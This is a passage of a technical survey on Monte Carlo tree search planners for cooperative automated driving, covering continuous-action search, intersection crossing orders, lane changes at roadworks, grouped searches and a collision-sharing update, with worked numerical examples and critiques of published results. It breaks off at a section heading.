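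New actions can be random, but the planner can also choose them with a rule called blind values. It draws several random candidates and gives each one the score

BV(a′) = min [ UCT(a) + ρ · d(a, a′) ]

The minimum is over all actions a that the search has already tried, d is the distance between two actions, and ρ puts distances and UCT values on a comparable scale. The candidate with the highest score joins the set. The score favours candidates far from anything tried so far early in the search, and those close to actions with high UCT values later.

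The planner then sorts the actions into nine groups by their meaning for the driver. Each group combines speeding up, slowing down or roughly keeping speed with staying in the lane or moving to the lane on the left or right. UCT first picks a group by the combined results of its actions, and then picks an action within that group. This steers the search towards, for example, lane changes to the left before it has found the best one.

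Group boundaries can separate actions that are nearly identical. One path may end just inside the current lane and another a few centimetres over the line. The planner therefore shares each result with similar actions, whatever their group. It measures similarity by

K(a, a′) = exp( −w · ‖a − a′‖² )

where a larger w makes the sharing narrower. With w = 1, two actions that differ by 0.5 m/s and have the same lateral movement have a similarity of 0.78, while at a difference of 2 m/s it is only 0.02. Suppose an action has an average score of 0.50 after four visits, and an action with a similarity of 0.78 to it scores 0.90. The first action's visit count rises to 4.78 and its average to about 0.57, although the search has not tried it again.

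Kurzer and colleagues tested the continuous planner in two street scenes. In the first, two cars approach each other where parked vehicles narrow the road, and they can pass at the same time only if one moves over. In the second, a car must get around a parked vehicle and merge with two moving cars. When the planner assumed that the others would hold their speed, its car braked hard in the first scene and almost stopped in the second. When it assumed they would cooperate, both cars in the first scene slowed only slightly. In the second, one of the moving cars sped up a little and the other slowed down to open a gap.

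The comparison shows the benefit of cooperation more than the quality of the search. In each case, the other cars behaved as the planner assumed, so the smoother result depended on their drivers making room. Kurzer and colleagues compared speed curves by eye and gave no iteration counts or success rates.

### Which extensions helped

Five years later, Kurzer provided much better evidence by testing the extensions in 15 simulated scenarios, including merges, oncoming traffic and mazes of obstacles, with up to eight vehicles. Each setting had 250 runs. A run succeeded if no vehicle collided, left the road or attempted a physically impossible action.

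A simple change made the largest difference. When the search drew an invalid action, such as one that left the road, it drew again instead of keeping it. Average success rose from 12% to 62% with 20 iterations and from 45% to 86% with 1,280. The three more elaborate extensions changed the improved rates by only a few percentage points:

| Extension | 20 iterations | 160 iterations | 1,280 iterations |
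| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind values | +10 | +2 | +2 |
| Similarity updates | +8 | −2 | −2 |
| Action groups | +5 | −3 | −5 |
| All three | +9 | +1 | −3 |

Kurzer suggests that sharing results between similar actions may make their value estimates less accurate. That would explain why sharing helps when a search has almost no data and hurts later. Consistent with this, similarity updates at 1,280 iterations lowered success by 10 to 16 points in overtaking with oncoming traffic and in two narrow passages, where a small sideways difference can determine whether a vehicle passes or crashes.

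Without these three extensions, the planner succeeded in about 97% of runs in the 12 easier scenarios with 1,280 iterations. In the three hardest, it succeeded in 70% of runs for a narrow passage with a gap in the middle, 54% for a maze with four vehicles and 12% for a maze with eight. The planner chose the actions of all the moving vehicles, so these rates are weak evidence of how it would perform in traffic with human drivers. The code is public under the name ProSeCo Planning.

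### Faster searches

Stegmaier, Kurzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Environments with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, published the computing times that the 2018 papers lack. One decision took 112 milliseconds with 1,000 iterations, 638 with 4,000 and 1,381 with 8,000. Each decision produced a plan of up to ten seconds, and the vehicles followed the first 0.8 seconds of it before planning again. About 4,000 iterations therefore fit between two decisions, but at that setting a car takes about 0.6 seconds to respond, which is not much quicker than a human driver.

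Suggesting good actions to the search can reduce the number of iterations it needs. Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner (2020), in *Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics*, trained a neural network on about 1.3 million actions from the planner's own solutions to 15 scenarios. For each vehicle, the network predicts a probability distribution with two or three peaks, since passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may both be reasonable. Each prediction takes less than 5 milliseconds. The best-performing variant drew the search's first actions from this distribution and left the rest of the search unchanged.

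With up to 500 iterations, the network raised the average success rate by about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 iterations and three peaks, the published rates average 76%, compared with 63% without the network. By 8,000 iterations, the benefit had nearly disappeared. In one scenario, with only 100 iterations, the network raised the success rate from zero in 100 runs to 80%. In a merging scenario with 8,000 iterations, however, the search succeeded in 97% of runs without the network and in about 40% with it. The network can evidently steer the search away from the right region, and extra iterations did not correct this. The tests also used the same 15 types of scenario as the training, with randomly varied starting positions and speeds, so they did not measure how well the network works on an unfamiliar road.

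Another option is to use several processor threads. *Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Domains* (Kurzer, Hörtnagl and Zöllner, 2020) compares two ways of doing this, with 50 runs per setting. In the first, the threads share a tree and run several rollouts from each new node. Averaging these rollouts brought no consistent improvement. Keeping only the best one helped with eight threads, because most random rollouts fail even when a good continuation exists. But this amounts to assuming that everyone will cooperate in the best possible way, which is risky near a driver who might close the gap.

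In the second approach, each thread grows its own tree from the same traffic state. Two trees are unlikely to contain the same continuous action, so their results are hard to combine. The most successful solution was a vote among the best actions from each tree, in which each action gains support from similar ones in other trees, weighted by their estimated values. If three trees yield slightly different lane changes and a fourth yields braking, one of the lane changes will usually win. In the nine hardest scenarios, voting roughly doubled the success rate at 100 iterations and raised it by about 45% up to 1,000 iterations, after which the gain tapered off.

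This is a modest gain for the extra computation. With a single thread, about 13% of those runs succeeded at 100 iterations and 21% at 200, so doubling the iterations achieved much of the same gain. Starting and managing the threads also took considerable time.

### Noisy sensors

All these searches start from an exact picture of the traffic, but real sensors make errors. Stegmaier and colleagues added random errors to the vehicles' measured positions, speeds, sizes and headings, among other things. The original planner's success rates fell, and in some scenarios more iterations lowered them further, because the search was improving its plans for a situation that differed slightly from the real one.

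To handle sensor errors, the planner draws many possible starting situations from the range of likely errors and grows a search tree for each. It then pools the results of similar actions across the trees and chooses an action that performs well in most of them. One selection rule subtracts a penalty from the average score of actions that the search has explored little. The other, conditional value at risk, scores each action only on the worst part of its results.

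For example, suppose one action scores 10 from nine starting situations and −50 from a tenth, while another always scores 3. The first has the better average, 4 against 3. A planner that averages only the worst fifth of the results gives the first action −20 and chooses the second.

In 300 runs per setting with noisy measurements, both rules clearly improved on the original planner. The first rule raised the success rate to nearly 100% in the six easiest scenarios, and the second needed more iterations to reach the same rates. With 1,000 iterations, the extra computation added only about 8 milliseconds per decision. With perfect sensors, both rules did slightly worse than the original planner because they allowed for errors that did not exist.

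### Learning what to reward

Someone still has to decide how much a smooth ride matters compared with reaching the desired speed. The group spent days tuning these weights by hand. Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn them from examples of good driving instead. Their method assumes that the probability of a trajectory τ grows exponentially with its total reward G:

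p(τ) ∝ exp( G(τ) )

A trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is thus about 2.7 times as likely. The method starts with random weights, lets the planner drive with them and compares the result with the examples. If the example cars stay closer to the middle of the lane than the planner's cars, the weight for staying in the middle goes up. The cycle then repeats with the new weights, 2,000 times in this study.

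The aim was to make automated cars drive in a way that people can anticipate, but the planner itself, not people, generated the example trajectories, 50 for each of six scenarios. The study therefore tests whether the method can reproduce a known style of driving, and it largely succeeded. With a small neural network as the reward model, the planner came within 1.3 metres of the examples on average, compared with 2.0 metres for a simple weighted sum. The share of cases in which cars reached their desired speed was about 46 percentage points higher with the learned rewards than with the hand-tuned ones, while the share in which they reached their desired lane was about 5 points lower. The network caused no more collisions than the hand-tuned rewards in any of the six scenarios.

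Kurzer repeated the experiment in the 2023 thesis with 12 scenarios and 4.5 hours of driving, again generated by the planner. In the best result, 0.9% of the trajectories ended in a collision. Recordings of human drivers would be a harder test, because the method learns one set of weights for all vehicles, whereas people differ in how they drive and how readily they make room for others.

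## Choosing the order of vehicles at an intersection (Xu and colleagues, 2019)

At an intersection without traffic lights, the difficult part for a group of CAVs is deciding the order in which they cross. Each vehicle already has a route, and once it has an entry time, a standard formula can be used to calculate how it should speed up or slow down to meet that time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search*, therefore use tree search only to choose the crossing order. Unlike the 2016 and 2018 planners, theirs relies on radio, which every vehicle uses to share its position, speed and intentions. All the vehicles follow one common order.

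### A tree of partial orders

The root of the tree is an empty order. Each branch from the root adds the vehicle that crosses first, each branch at the next level adds the second, and so on until every vehicle has a place. The node CA stands for all orders in which C goes first and A second, and the leaf CAB is one complete order for three vehicles.

The depth of this tree equals the number of vehicles, regardless of how long they take to cross. Xu and colleagues ban lane changes near the intersection, so a car can't pass the one in front of it, and only the first unplaced vehicle in each lane can come next in the order. With four lanes, a node has at most four branches, compared with 43 million in a tree of joint actions for eight CAVs.

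Lane order removes most of the possibilities by itself. Twenty vehicles have 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If they stand five to a lane in four lanes, only one of the 5! arrangements within each lane is possible, which leaves

20! / (5!)⁴ ≈ 11.7 billion

That is still far too many to check. At a tenth of a millisecond per order, it would take about two weeks.

### From an order to arrival times

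To compare orders, the planner needs to know how much delay each one causes. It divides the middle of the intersection into small areas called conflict subzones and lists the ones that each vehicle's path crosses. It then takes the vehicles in the chosen order and gives vehicle i an arrival time at each subzone z:

t(i, z) = max[ t_min(i, z), t_last(z) + Δ ]

Here t_min is the earliest time the vehicle could arrive driving as fast as allowed, t_last is the arrival time of the previous vehicle in that subzone, and Δ is a safety gap of 1.5 seconds after a vehicle that goes straight or turns right and 2 seconds after one that turns left. Xu and colleagues made these gaps slightly larger than necessary to allow for position errors and communication delays. Vehicles cross at constant speed, so waiting for one subzone also delays a vehicle's arrival at the others.

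The search minimizes the total delay, which compares each vehicle's arrival at its first subzone with the earliest possible time:

J = Σᵢ [ t(i, first) − t_min(i, first) ]

Suppose cars A and C approach from opposite directions and go straight, while B turns left from the side road across both their paths. Their earliest arrival times are 5.0 seconds for A, 5.2 for B and 5.4 for C. To simplify the arithmetic, each car has a single arrival time for the whole intersection.

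| Order | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 4.4 s |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 s |
| B, A, C or B, C, A | 7.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.0 s |
| C, B, A | 8.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 s |

The usual rule for such intersections is first in, first out (FIFO), where vehicles cross in the order they entered radio range. If that order was A, B, C, FIFO causes 4.4 seconds of delay. Letting B wait for the other two reduces the delay to 1.7 seconds, because A and C can cross at the same time.

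If a fourth car, D, follows A, also goes straight and could arrive at 6.6 seconds, the best order becomes A, C, D, B. The total delay is then 2.9 seconds, all of it for B. Sending B ahead of D would make the total 4.0 seconds. Another car 1.6 seconds behind D would delay B further.

### Rollouts with two rules

Each pass of the search has the usual four steps, and UCT selects the branches. The rollout completes a partial order, and the score of the new node combines two delays:

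Q = ω · J_partial + (1 − ω) · J_best

J_partial is the delay of the vehicles placed so far, and J_best is the delay of the best complete order that the rollouts found from that node. The planner first rescales both to between 0 and 1. In the main tests ω is 0.85, so J_partial gets most of the weight. The constant in the exploration bonus is 0.05.

Completing the orders at random would say little about a node, since most random orders are poor. Xu and colleagues use two rules instead:

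- Within a lane, the vehicle nearest the intersection goes first.
- Among vehicles that cross the same subzone, the one with the earlier arrival time goes first.

The rollout compares the front unplaced vehicles in each lane. If one of them would be earliest at every subzone, it comes next in the order. Otherwise, the rollout picks one at random. The earliest-vehicle rule is close to FIFO, which would be a weakness if it governed the whole search, but it applies only in the rollouts. Expansion still adds branches at random, so the tree can contain orders that the rule would never produce.

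When time runs out, the planner returns the best complete order it has found, whereas Han and colleagues choose the action with the best average. Keeping the single best result is sound here because the model has no randomness, so the same order always produces the same delay. If the rollouts included human drivers, the best result might come more from a driver's lucky reaction than from a good order.

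### How good the orders are

The main test intersection has three lanes on each of its four approaches and 36 conflict subzones. Vehicles arrive at random, and the planner chooses a new order every 2 seconds. The orders improved steeply as the search grew from 10 to 1,000 nodes and hardly at all after that. An ordinary personal computer could search 1,000 nodes in about 0.1 seconds, so Xu and colleagues set the time limit at 0.1 seconds. In one case with 50 vehicles, the search covered about two thousand of the more than 10⁴⁶ possible orders.

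Xu and colleagues checked every valid order for a smaller case, in which twenty vehicles approached an intersection with one lane on each side. There were nearly 10 billion valid orders (a split of six, five, five and four vehicles would give 9.8 billion). The order from the tree search ranked 648th, while the FIFO order ranked about 4.56 billionth, close to the average rank of a randomly drawn order. This is only one traffic situation, but exact rankings of a planner's answer are rare.

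Each row of the next comparison comes from 20 minutes of simulated traffic at the larger intersection:

| Arrivals per lane per hour | FIFO: average delay | Tree search: average delay | FIFO: vehicles through | Tree search: vehicles through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 1.3 s | 0.4 s | 589 | 605 |
| 300 | 39.8 s | 1.1 s | 1,095 | 1,168 |
| 450 | 41.7 s | 4.9 s | 1,205 | 1,766 |

At the highest demand, about 1,800 vehicles should arrive in 20 minutes. The tree search gets nearly all of them through, while FIFO leaves about a third waiting. With a queue growing that fast, the vehicles that did get through under FIFO would have waited more than three minutes on average. The published figure of 41.7 seconds therefore probably excludes time spent queueing before the control zone, where the planner manages vehicles, and understates the difference between the two methods.

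FIFO is a weak opponent, however. Xu, Cassandras and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Cooperative Driving Strategies for CAVs at Signal-Free Intersections*, added a stronger one called dynamic resequencing. It keeps the existing order and, whenever a new vehicle arrives, inserts that vehicle at the best position. With one lane on each approach and 450 arrivals per lane per hour, the results were:

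| Strategy | Average delay | Energy index | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIFO | 6.3 s | 1.86 | under 0.2 ms |
| Dynamic resequencing | 4.4 s | 0.77 | under 4 ms |
| Tree search | 4.1 s | 0.92 | up to 100 ms |

Dynamic resequencing, which considers about four orders per new vehicle, thus achieves most of the gain over FIFO. The tree search reduces the delay by a further 8% but takes at least 25 times as long to compute when it uses its full time limit. The cars also use more energy under the tree search, because it may reorder all of them every 2 seconds and they have to change speed to match. Xu and colleagues recommend the tree search when enough computing power is available and dynamic resequencing when it isn't.

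Both methods can be unfair in heavy traffic. Like car B in the example, a vehicle that blocks several others tends to go last, and whole lanes can back up while compatible streams flow past. In a test with more traffic than the intersection could handle, travel times averaged 39.1 seconds under dynamic resequencing, with a standard deviation of 6.7 seconds, and 42.3 seconds under FIFO, with a standard deviation of 3.4 seconds. For the tree search, Xu and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from a branch's UCT value for each position where it differs from a reference order. They tested a similar remedy for dynamic resequencing, but not this one.

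### When some of the drivers are human

The 2019 planner assumes that every vehicle is a CAV and that messages arrive instantly and completely. A human driver would not receive the instructions that make up a passing order. The planner could give an HDV a place in the order with a predicted arrival time, but the schedule for every vehicle after it would depend on that prediction. If a human drives C in the example and arrives one second late, at 6.4 seconds, B's slot at 6.9 seconds leaves a gap of 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5. The planner might not choose a new order for another 2 seconds.

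Traffic lights avoid part of this problem by controlling when human drivers go. Two planners for mixed traffic rely on them. In *Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Isolated Signalized Intersections* (2021), the search picks only the lane changes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search-Based Mixed Traffic Flow Control Algorithm for Arterial Intersections*, by Cheng, Hu and colleagues, covers a one-lane road. Without lights, the planner has to allow for a range of human behaviour. *Safety-Critical Multi-Agent MCTS for Mixed Traffic Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections*, by Lin, Lan and colleagues, which the University of Glasgow announced in September 2025, covers the same kind of intersection as Xu and colleagues, but with HDVs present. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) assumes more uncertainty about HDVs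 in the outer lane than in the inner one. Both of these planners search over the vehicles' movements and not just their order.

### Adding lane changes below the order

Lane changes cannot be banned where roadworks close a lane. *A Bi-Level Cooperative Driving Strategy Allowing Lane Changes* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) splits this problem into two levels. The upper level is the same search over passing orders, applied to the stretch beside the roadworks. The lower level turns each order into trajectories, including the lane changes, and returns the resulting delay to the search.

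The test road has three lanes, and the first is closed. Vehicles in lane 1 must move to lane 2, those in lane 3 must stay where they are, and those in lane 2 may either go straight on or move to lane 3. A vehicle in lane 2 can therefore appear in the tree in two versions. The lower level plans the vehicles one at a time, so that each avoids the ones ahead of it in the order. It takes lane-change paths from a prepared set according to the vehicle's speed, and treats a vehicle as occupying both lanes until it has finished changing. Before a lane change can start, the gap to the vehicle in front must be at least

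F = v·ρ + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

where v is the speed of the vehicle behind, ρ its safety time gap and b its braking rate, while v_f and b_f are the speed and maximum braking rate of the vehicle in front. With both at 15 m/s, a time gap of 1 second and braking rates of 5 and 7 m/s², the gap has to be at least 21 metres.

In an example with seven CAVs, FIFO lets the first vehicle from the closed lane merge at once, so traffic in lane 2 has to slow down. The tree search lets two vehicles pass before that vehicle merges. It also moves vehicle 6 from lane 2 to lane 3 to leave more space for vehicle 7, which has to merge.

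This search covers about 200 nodes in half a second, taking roughly 25 times as long per node as the intersection search, because the lower level has to compute a full set of trajectories for each order. Over 10 minutes of traffic at 1,800 vehicles per hour, the average delay was 0.97 seconds, compared with 1.74 under FIFO. At 2,400 vehicles per hour, it was 3.35 seconds compared with 6.89, and 382 vehicles got through instead of 372. At 360 vehicles per hour, the two methods gave identical results. Xu and colleagues also found little gain when the road was very full, because there was no space left to reorder vehicles. They again assumed that every vehicle was a CAV and left the effect of lower penetration rates to later studies.

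### Forming a platoon one lane change at a time

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely and coordinate their speeds by radio. On a real road, these vehicles start out scattered over several lanes with other traffic between them. Liu and colleagues designed a decentralized tree search to form them into a platoon. Han and colleagues describe this method as breaking the planning for many vehicles into a series of lane-change tasks. If three CAVs, each with nine possible actions, plan one after another, they have 27 options to consider at every step, compared with 729 if they plan jointly.

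Lane changes matter most for platooning when few vehicles are connected. If 20% of the vehicles are CAVs and they are mixed at random, the vehicle directly ahead of a CAV has a 20% chance of being connected. If the CAV can also consider the vehicles ahead in the lanes on either side, the chance that at least one of the three is connected rises to 49%. In the simulations in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025), CAVs that could change lanes to follow a connected vehicle joined platoons significantly more often, particularly when few vehicles were connected.

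### Searching in small groups

Another way to divide the problem is by location, since a vehicle merging at one end of a road has little effect on one changing lanes at the other. *TrafficMCTS* (Fu, Wen and colleagues, 2023), which generates realistic traffic for simulators, sorts the vehicles into groups of at most three and runs a joint search within each group. An earlier version by Wen, Cai and colleagues (2023) made decisions jointly for all the vehicles, and the search tree became unmanageable as their number grew.

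Two vehicles count as interacting unless they are far apart, their intentions don't affect each other or, on a merging road, neither is near the merge. For the distance along the road, the threshold is

s = (v_rear − v_front)·T + ½·(a_acc − a_dec)·T² + 2 m

if the rear vehicle is at least as fast as the front one, and just 2 metres if it is slower. T is 3 seconds, and the vehicles accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². At equal speeds the threshold is therefore 11 metres, and if the rear vehicle is 2 m/s faster, it is 17. The formula has an odd jump. A rear vehicle that is 0.1 m/s slower has a threshold of 2 metres, although it would close the gap by 8.7 metres in 3 seconds if it accelerated while the front vehicle braked.

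Groups that don't affect one another can plan in parallel. Otherwise, the group in front plans first, and the next group treats that plan as fixed. Human-driven vehicles don't belong to any group, and the search predicts their motion with the Intelligent Driver Model. With five actions per vehicle, nine connected and automated vehicles have about 1.95 million joint actions per step, whereas three groups of three have 125 each.

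Fu and colleagues compared grouping by interaction with random grouping and with a sequential search that gave priority to the vehicles in front at every step. Each method had ten runs on a merging road with three, six or nine vehicles, all automated. With nine vehicles, 31.1% completed their intended manoeuvres under the sequential search, 81.1% with random groups and 88.9% with groups based on interaction. With six vehicles, the rates were 56.7%, 80% and 95%. These figures come from the paper's text; its results table gives *TrafficMCTS* the same rates as random grouping, 80.0% and 81.1%, which looks like a copying error. The rates are consistent with counting vehicles across the ten runs, so the advantage over random groups with nine vehicles is seven vehicles out of 90. The advantage in time is smaller but consistent, at 4.6 seconds per manoeuvre against 5.7 for random groups and 11.7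 for the sequential search.

Each vehicle also has a social value orientation, which *TrafficMCTS* expresses as an angle φ:

R = cos φ · R_self + sin φ · R_others

At 45 degrees the two parts have equal weight, much like λ = 1, and at 0 degrees the vehicle is selfish. But the second part is narrower than what λ weights, because it covers only penalties for inconsiderate acts such as cutting in and making the vehicle behind brake. When two of five vehicles on a simulated freeway became selfish, the average time to finish a manoeuvre fell from 5.3 to 4.3 seconds, but the smallest gap shrank from 13.5 to 7.6 metres.

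Two runs at a roundabout entrance included human drivers, with three HDVs and seven CAVs. In the second run, one HDV changed lanes without warning and another made an emergency stop, and the search had predicted neither. Two CAVs abandoned their manoeuvres in time because a separate trajectory planner checks for collisions every 0.3 seconds, while the tree search makes new decisions only every 1.5 to 6 seconds. In a larger simulation, the system controlled 80 vehicles on a road network slightly faster than real time and without collisions.

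### What a divided search can miss

Han and colleagues object that methods like these simplify the problem to make the search feasible, and may overlook better strategies that depend on vehicles acting together. This objection has little force for the 2019 intersection planner. Once the routes and the order are fixed, a vehicle gains nothing by arriving later than the rule requires, and may hold up the vehicles after it. The best order therefore gives the lowest total delay possible in that model for the vehicles present. The planner may not find the best order, but the case with 20 vehicles suggests that the order it finds is nearly as good.

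The situation is different when vehicles can change lanes, because one vehicle's best path then depends on what another does. The sequential search in the *TrafficMCTS* comparison did badly partly for this reason. Fu and colleagues point out that a vehicle with high priority could never yield to one with lower priority, which ruled out some workable solutions. The test doesn't isolate that effect, since the sequential search also had an average of 12.7 million available actions per node, compared with 29 for the grouped one. A separate test of group sizes gives clearer evidence, because planning each vehicle in its own group was fast but left dangerously small gaps between vehicles.

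One vehicle can still help another when the problem is divided, but only if the same search covers both the helper's choice and the other vehicle's benefit. At the roadworks, vehicle 6 made room for vehicle 7 because the tree included that lane change and the search scored every order by total delay.

Grouping could easily separate the boxed-in CAV from its helper, which is about 10 metres ahead in the next lane. If the helper is travelling even slightly faster, the threshold is 2 metres, and the two CAVs end up in different groups. The helper then has no reason to brake, and the other CAV stays trapped at least until the next regrouping. The test also compares only two vehicles at a time, so it would not detect that the helper can open a gap by slowing the human driver between them. A joint search for these two CAVs would have only 25 combinations of actions per step, so separating them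 saves almost no computation.

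## Searching joint actions directly on a three-lane road (Han and colleagues, 2024 to 2025)

In Han and colleagues' method, a central coordinator plans for both CAVs in a single search. Most of the method deals with how to explore the 81 joint actions per step using only 200 rollouts. They published the work in September 2024 and revised it in August 2025. The group's later paper, *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making* (Han, Zhang and Meng, 2026), uses a longer version of the search, with 1,200 rollouts, as a benchmark for learned driving policies.

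### The test road and its drivers

The test road is 300 metres long, with three lanes in one direction. Two CAVs and four HDVs start at random positions in random lanes, all at 10 m/s. One CAV has to reach an exit 150 metres along the road, and the other has to leave the road in the rightmost lane. Vehicles accelerate at 3.5 m/s² and can reach 20 m/s.

The HDVs follow two models from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The Krauss model sets their speed, and a model called LC2013 decides when they change lanes. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give the Krauss model's original formula for the safe speed, the highest at which a driver can still stop in time:

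v_safe = −b·τ + √( (b·τ)² + V² + 2·b·g )

V is the speed of the car ahead, g is the gap to it, b is the braking rate, and τ is a time headway that works like a reaction time. If b is 4 m/s² and τ is 1 second, a driver 10 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s has a safe speed of 10 m/s. If the car ahead has slowed to 8 m/s and the gap is still 10 metres, the safe speed falls to 8.6 m/s. The model also limits the driver's speed to the maximum speed and to what the car can reach in one step.

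Drivers who follow this rule never hit the car ahead if they start in a safe state and the time step is no longer than τ. Erdmann and Wagner point out that this is a problem for studying traffic safety. The guarantee does not protect a CAV that moves into a gap that is too short, and Han and colleagues switched off the simulator's active safety checks. Collisions in their tests should therefore mainly reflect the planner's decisions and some unlucky starting positions, with hardly any due to human error.

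In LC2013, drivers change lanes for four reasons, in order of priority: to stay on their route, to help another vehicle, to pass a slower one, and to clear the overtaking lane. Erdmann explains in *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* that the wish to overtake builds up over time. If the left lane allows a speed v and the current lane a lower speed u, the driver's running total rises by (v − u)/v at each step, and the driver tries to move left once it exceeds 0.2. With 12 m/s on the left and 10 m/s in the current lane, this takes two steps. The threshold for moving right is ten times as high. Drivers who cannot change lanes to help a blocked vehicle adjust their speed slightly instead, which makes the simulated traffic more cooperative than some real traffic.

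### What the reward pays for

The 2024 version of the paper gives the reward for one time step as

r = (1/N) · ( w₁·Σ r_speed + w₂·N_arrived + w₃·N_collision + w₄·N_LC )

Here N is the number of vehicles, including HDVs. The terms cover speed, vehicles that reach their destination, collisions and lane changes, and the weights w set their relative importance. In practice, the last term adds a small reward for staying in lane.

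The speed term gives a vehicle a fixed credit if it accelerates, or if it holds its speed above a threshold. Han and colleagues chose this over a reward proportional to speed because one step of acceleration adds only 0.35 m/s. At 10 m/s, a proportional reward would differ by 3.5% between accelerating and holding speed, which is a weak signal for a search with few rollouts.

The fixed credit can unintentionally reward a car for repeatedly braking and accelerating. Suppose the threshold is 15 m/s and a car is stuck behind another at 10 m/s. The car earns nothing by holding its speed, but it earns the credit at every second step if it alternates between braking and accelerating. The reward shaping in the macro-action planner by Kurzer and colleagues prevents this.

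The formula also penalizes a car too little for braking to help another. A car that brakes for 15 steps loses 15 credits and 5.25 m/s of speed, but it earns full credit for each step it spends regaining that speed, just like a car that never slowed down.

### Marking down similar actions

When a rollout ends in a collision, an ordinary search records only that one joint action was bad. But the crash often depends on only one vehicle's move. If CAV 1 moved left into an occupied lane, it would probably have crashed whatever CAV 2 did. Han and colleagues therefore use a *parallel update*. After a collision, the search also lowers the scores of sibling nodes (other joint actions available from the same state) in which the crashed vehicle makes the same sideways move. This update shares only dangerous results, whereas the continuous planner by Kurzer and colleagues also shares good results between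 similar actions.

The paper numbers the joint actions from 0 to 80 and works through a collision of CAV 1 after action 20. By the order in which the paper lists the moves, both CAVs accelerate and change lanes to the left in this action. CAV 1 can make the same lane change at three speeds, and CAV 2 has nine possible actions, which gives a group of 27. Han and colleagues spare three of them (9, 36 and 63), because braking might still avoid the collision. Each cell of this table stands for three joint actions, since CAV 2 can move left, stay in lane or move right:

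| CAV 1 moves left and... | CAV 2 brakes | CAV 2 holds its speed | CAV 2 accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| brakes | marked down | spared | marked down |
| holds its speed | marked down | marked down | marked down |
| accelerates | marked down | marked down | marked down (includes action 20) |

CAV 1 brakes in nine of the 27 actions, but only the three in which CAV 2 holds its speed avoid a penalty. The reason for sparing those three applies equally to the other six, so this may be a mistake in the example.

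The update gives the bad result a weight of 0.01 in each sibling's average, compared with 1 for a real visit. For a sibling whose real visits have a total weight W and a total score R, the new average is

Q = ( R + 0.01 · Q_bad ) / ( W + 0.01 )

Suppose the collision scores −80. The average of a sibling with five earlier visits barely changes, from 20 to 19.8. An untried sibling has no other data, so its average becomes −80 despite the small weight. One real visit with a score of 20 would raise that average to 19.

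However, that visit may never happen. The update does not raise the sibling's visit count, so the sibling keeps the full bonus of an untried action. With c = 21, a prior of 1 and 50 visits to the parent node, the bonus is about 42 and the sibling's total is about −38. A safe action with an average of 20 after three visits has a total of about 41. After 200 visits to the parent, the sibling's total is still about −32. With these numbers and this budget, the search would not return to the sibling as long as it had a reasonable alternative, although Han and colleagues describe their method as a softer form of pruning because it keeps every action available.

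The parallel update speeds up the search. In a decision that Han and colleagues examined in detail, the plain search used its first 18 rollouts, 9% of its budget, on actions that all led to collisions. The parallel update ruled out large parts of the action space after a few rollouts. Suppose a left lane change by either CAV would cause a collision. This rules out 45 of the 81 joint actions, since 27 include a left lane change by CAV 1, 27 include one by CAV 2, and nine are counted in both groups. A plain search would need 45 collisions to rule them all out, while the parallel update would need little more than two.

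### How similar the actions are

To justify the grouping, Han and colleagues compare times to collision. TTC is the distance to the other vehicle divided by the closing speed, meaning the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. They compare the TTC after one step of holding speed with the TTC after one step of accelerating, and conclude that the difference is always below 15%. For a distance of 20 metres, a step of 0.1 seconds and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², their formula gives these values:

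| Closing speed | TTC after holding speed | TTC after accelerating | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 1.90 s | 1.83 s | 3.5% |
| 5 m/s | 3.90 s | 3.64 s | 6.6% |
| 2 m/s | 9.90 s | 8.42 s | 15.0% |
| 1 m/s | 19.9 s | 14.7 s | 26.0% |

The limit of 15% thus holds only for closing speeds above about 2 m/s. Han and colleagues justify this limit by citing normal speeds of 30 to 60 km/h on urban main roads, but those speeds are relative to the road. Two cars both travelling at 50 km/h have a closing speed of zero. Every test run also begins with closing speeds of zero, because all six vehicles start at 10 m/s. The TTC to the car ahead is then infinite if a car holds its speed and about 57 seconds if it accelerates for one step.

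The percentage error is largest where the vehicles approach each other slowly, which limits the harm. At a distance of 20 metres, both 14.7 and 19.9 seconds are safe. A better argument for grouping the three speeds is that they barely change a car's position within a tenth of a second. Accelerating instead of holding speed moves the car forward by less than 2 centimetres, and the difference between accelerating and braking is 3.5 centimetres. A lane change that causes a collision within that step would almost certainly have caused one at any of the three speeds.

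But TTC accounts for only part of the grouping. CAV 1's three speeds contribute a factor of three, and CAV 2's nine actions contribute the rest. Ignoring CAV 2's choice makes sense if CAV 1 has hit a human-driven car, but not if the two CAVs have hit each other.

Suppose CAV 1 and CAV 2 are level with each other in the two outer lanes, and both move into the empty middle lane. Either move would have been safe alone, but together they cause a collision. The search then lowers the scores of nearly all joint actions in which CAV 1 changes lanes, including those in which CAV 2 stays in its lane. It may do the same for CAV 2's lane change. A single bad rollout could therefore lead the search to discard the two best options, in which only one of the vehicles changes lanes. One possible remedy is to apply the parallel update only to collisions with HDVs, and to count a collision between CAVs only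 against the joint action that caused it.

### Steering the search towards speed

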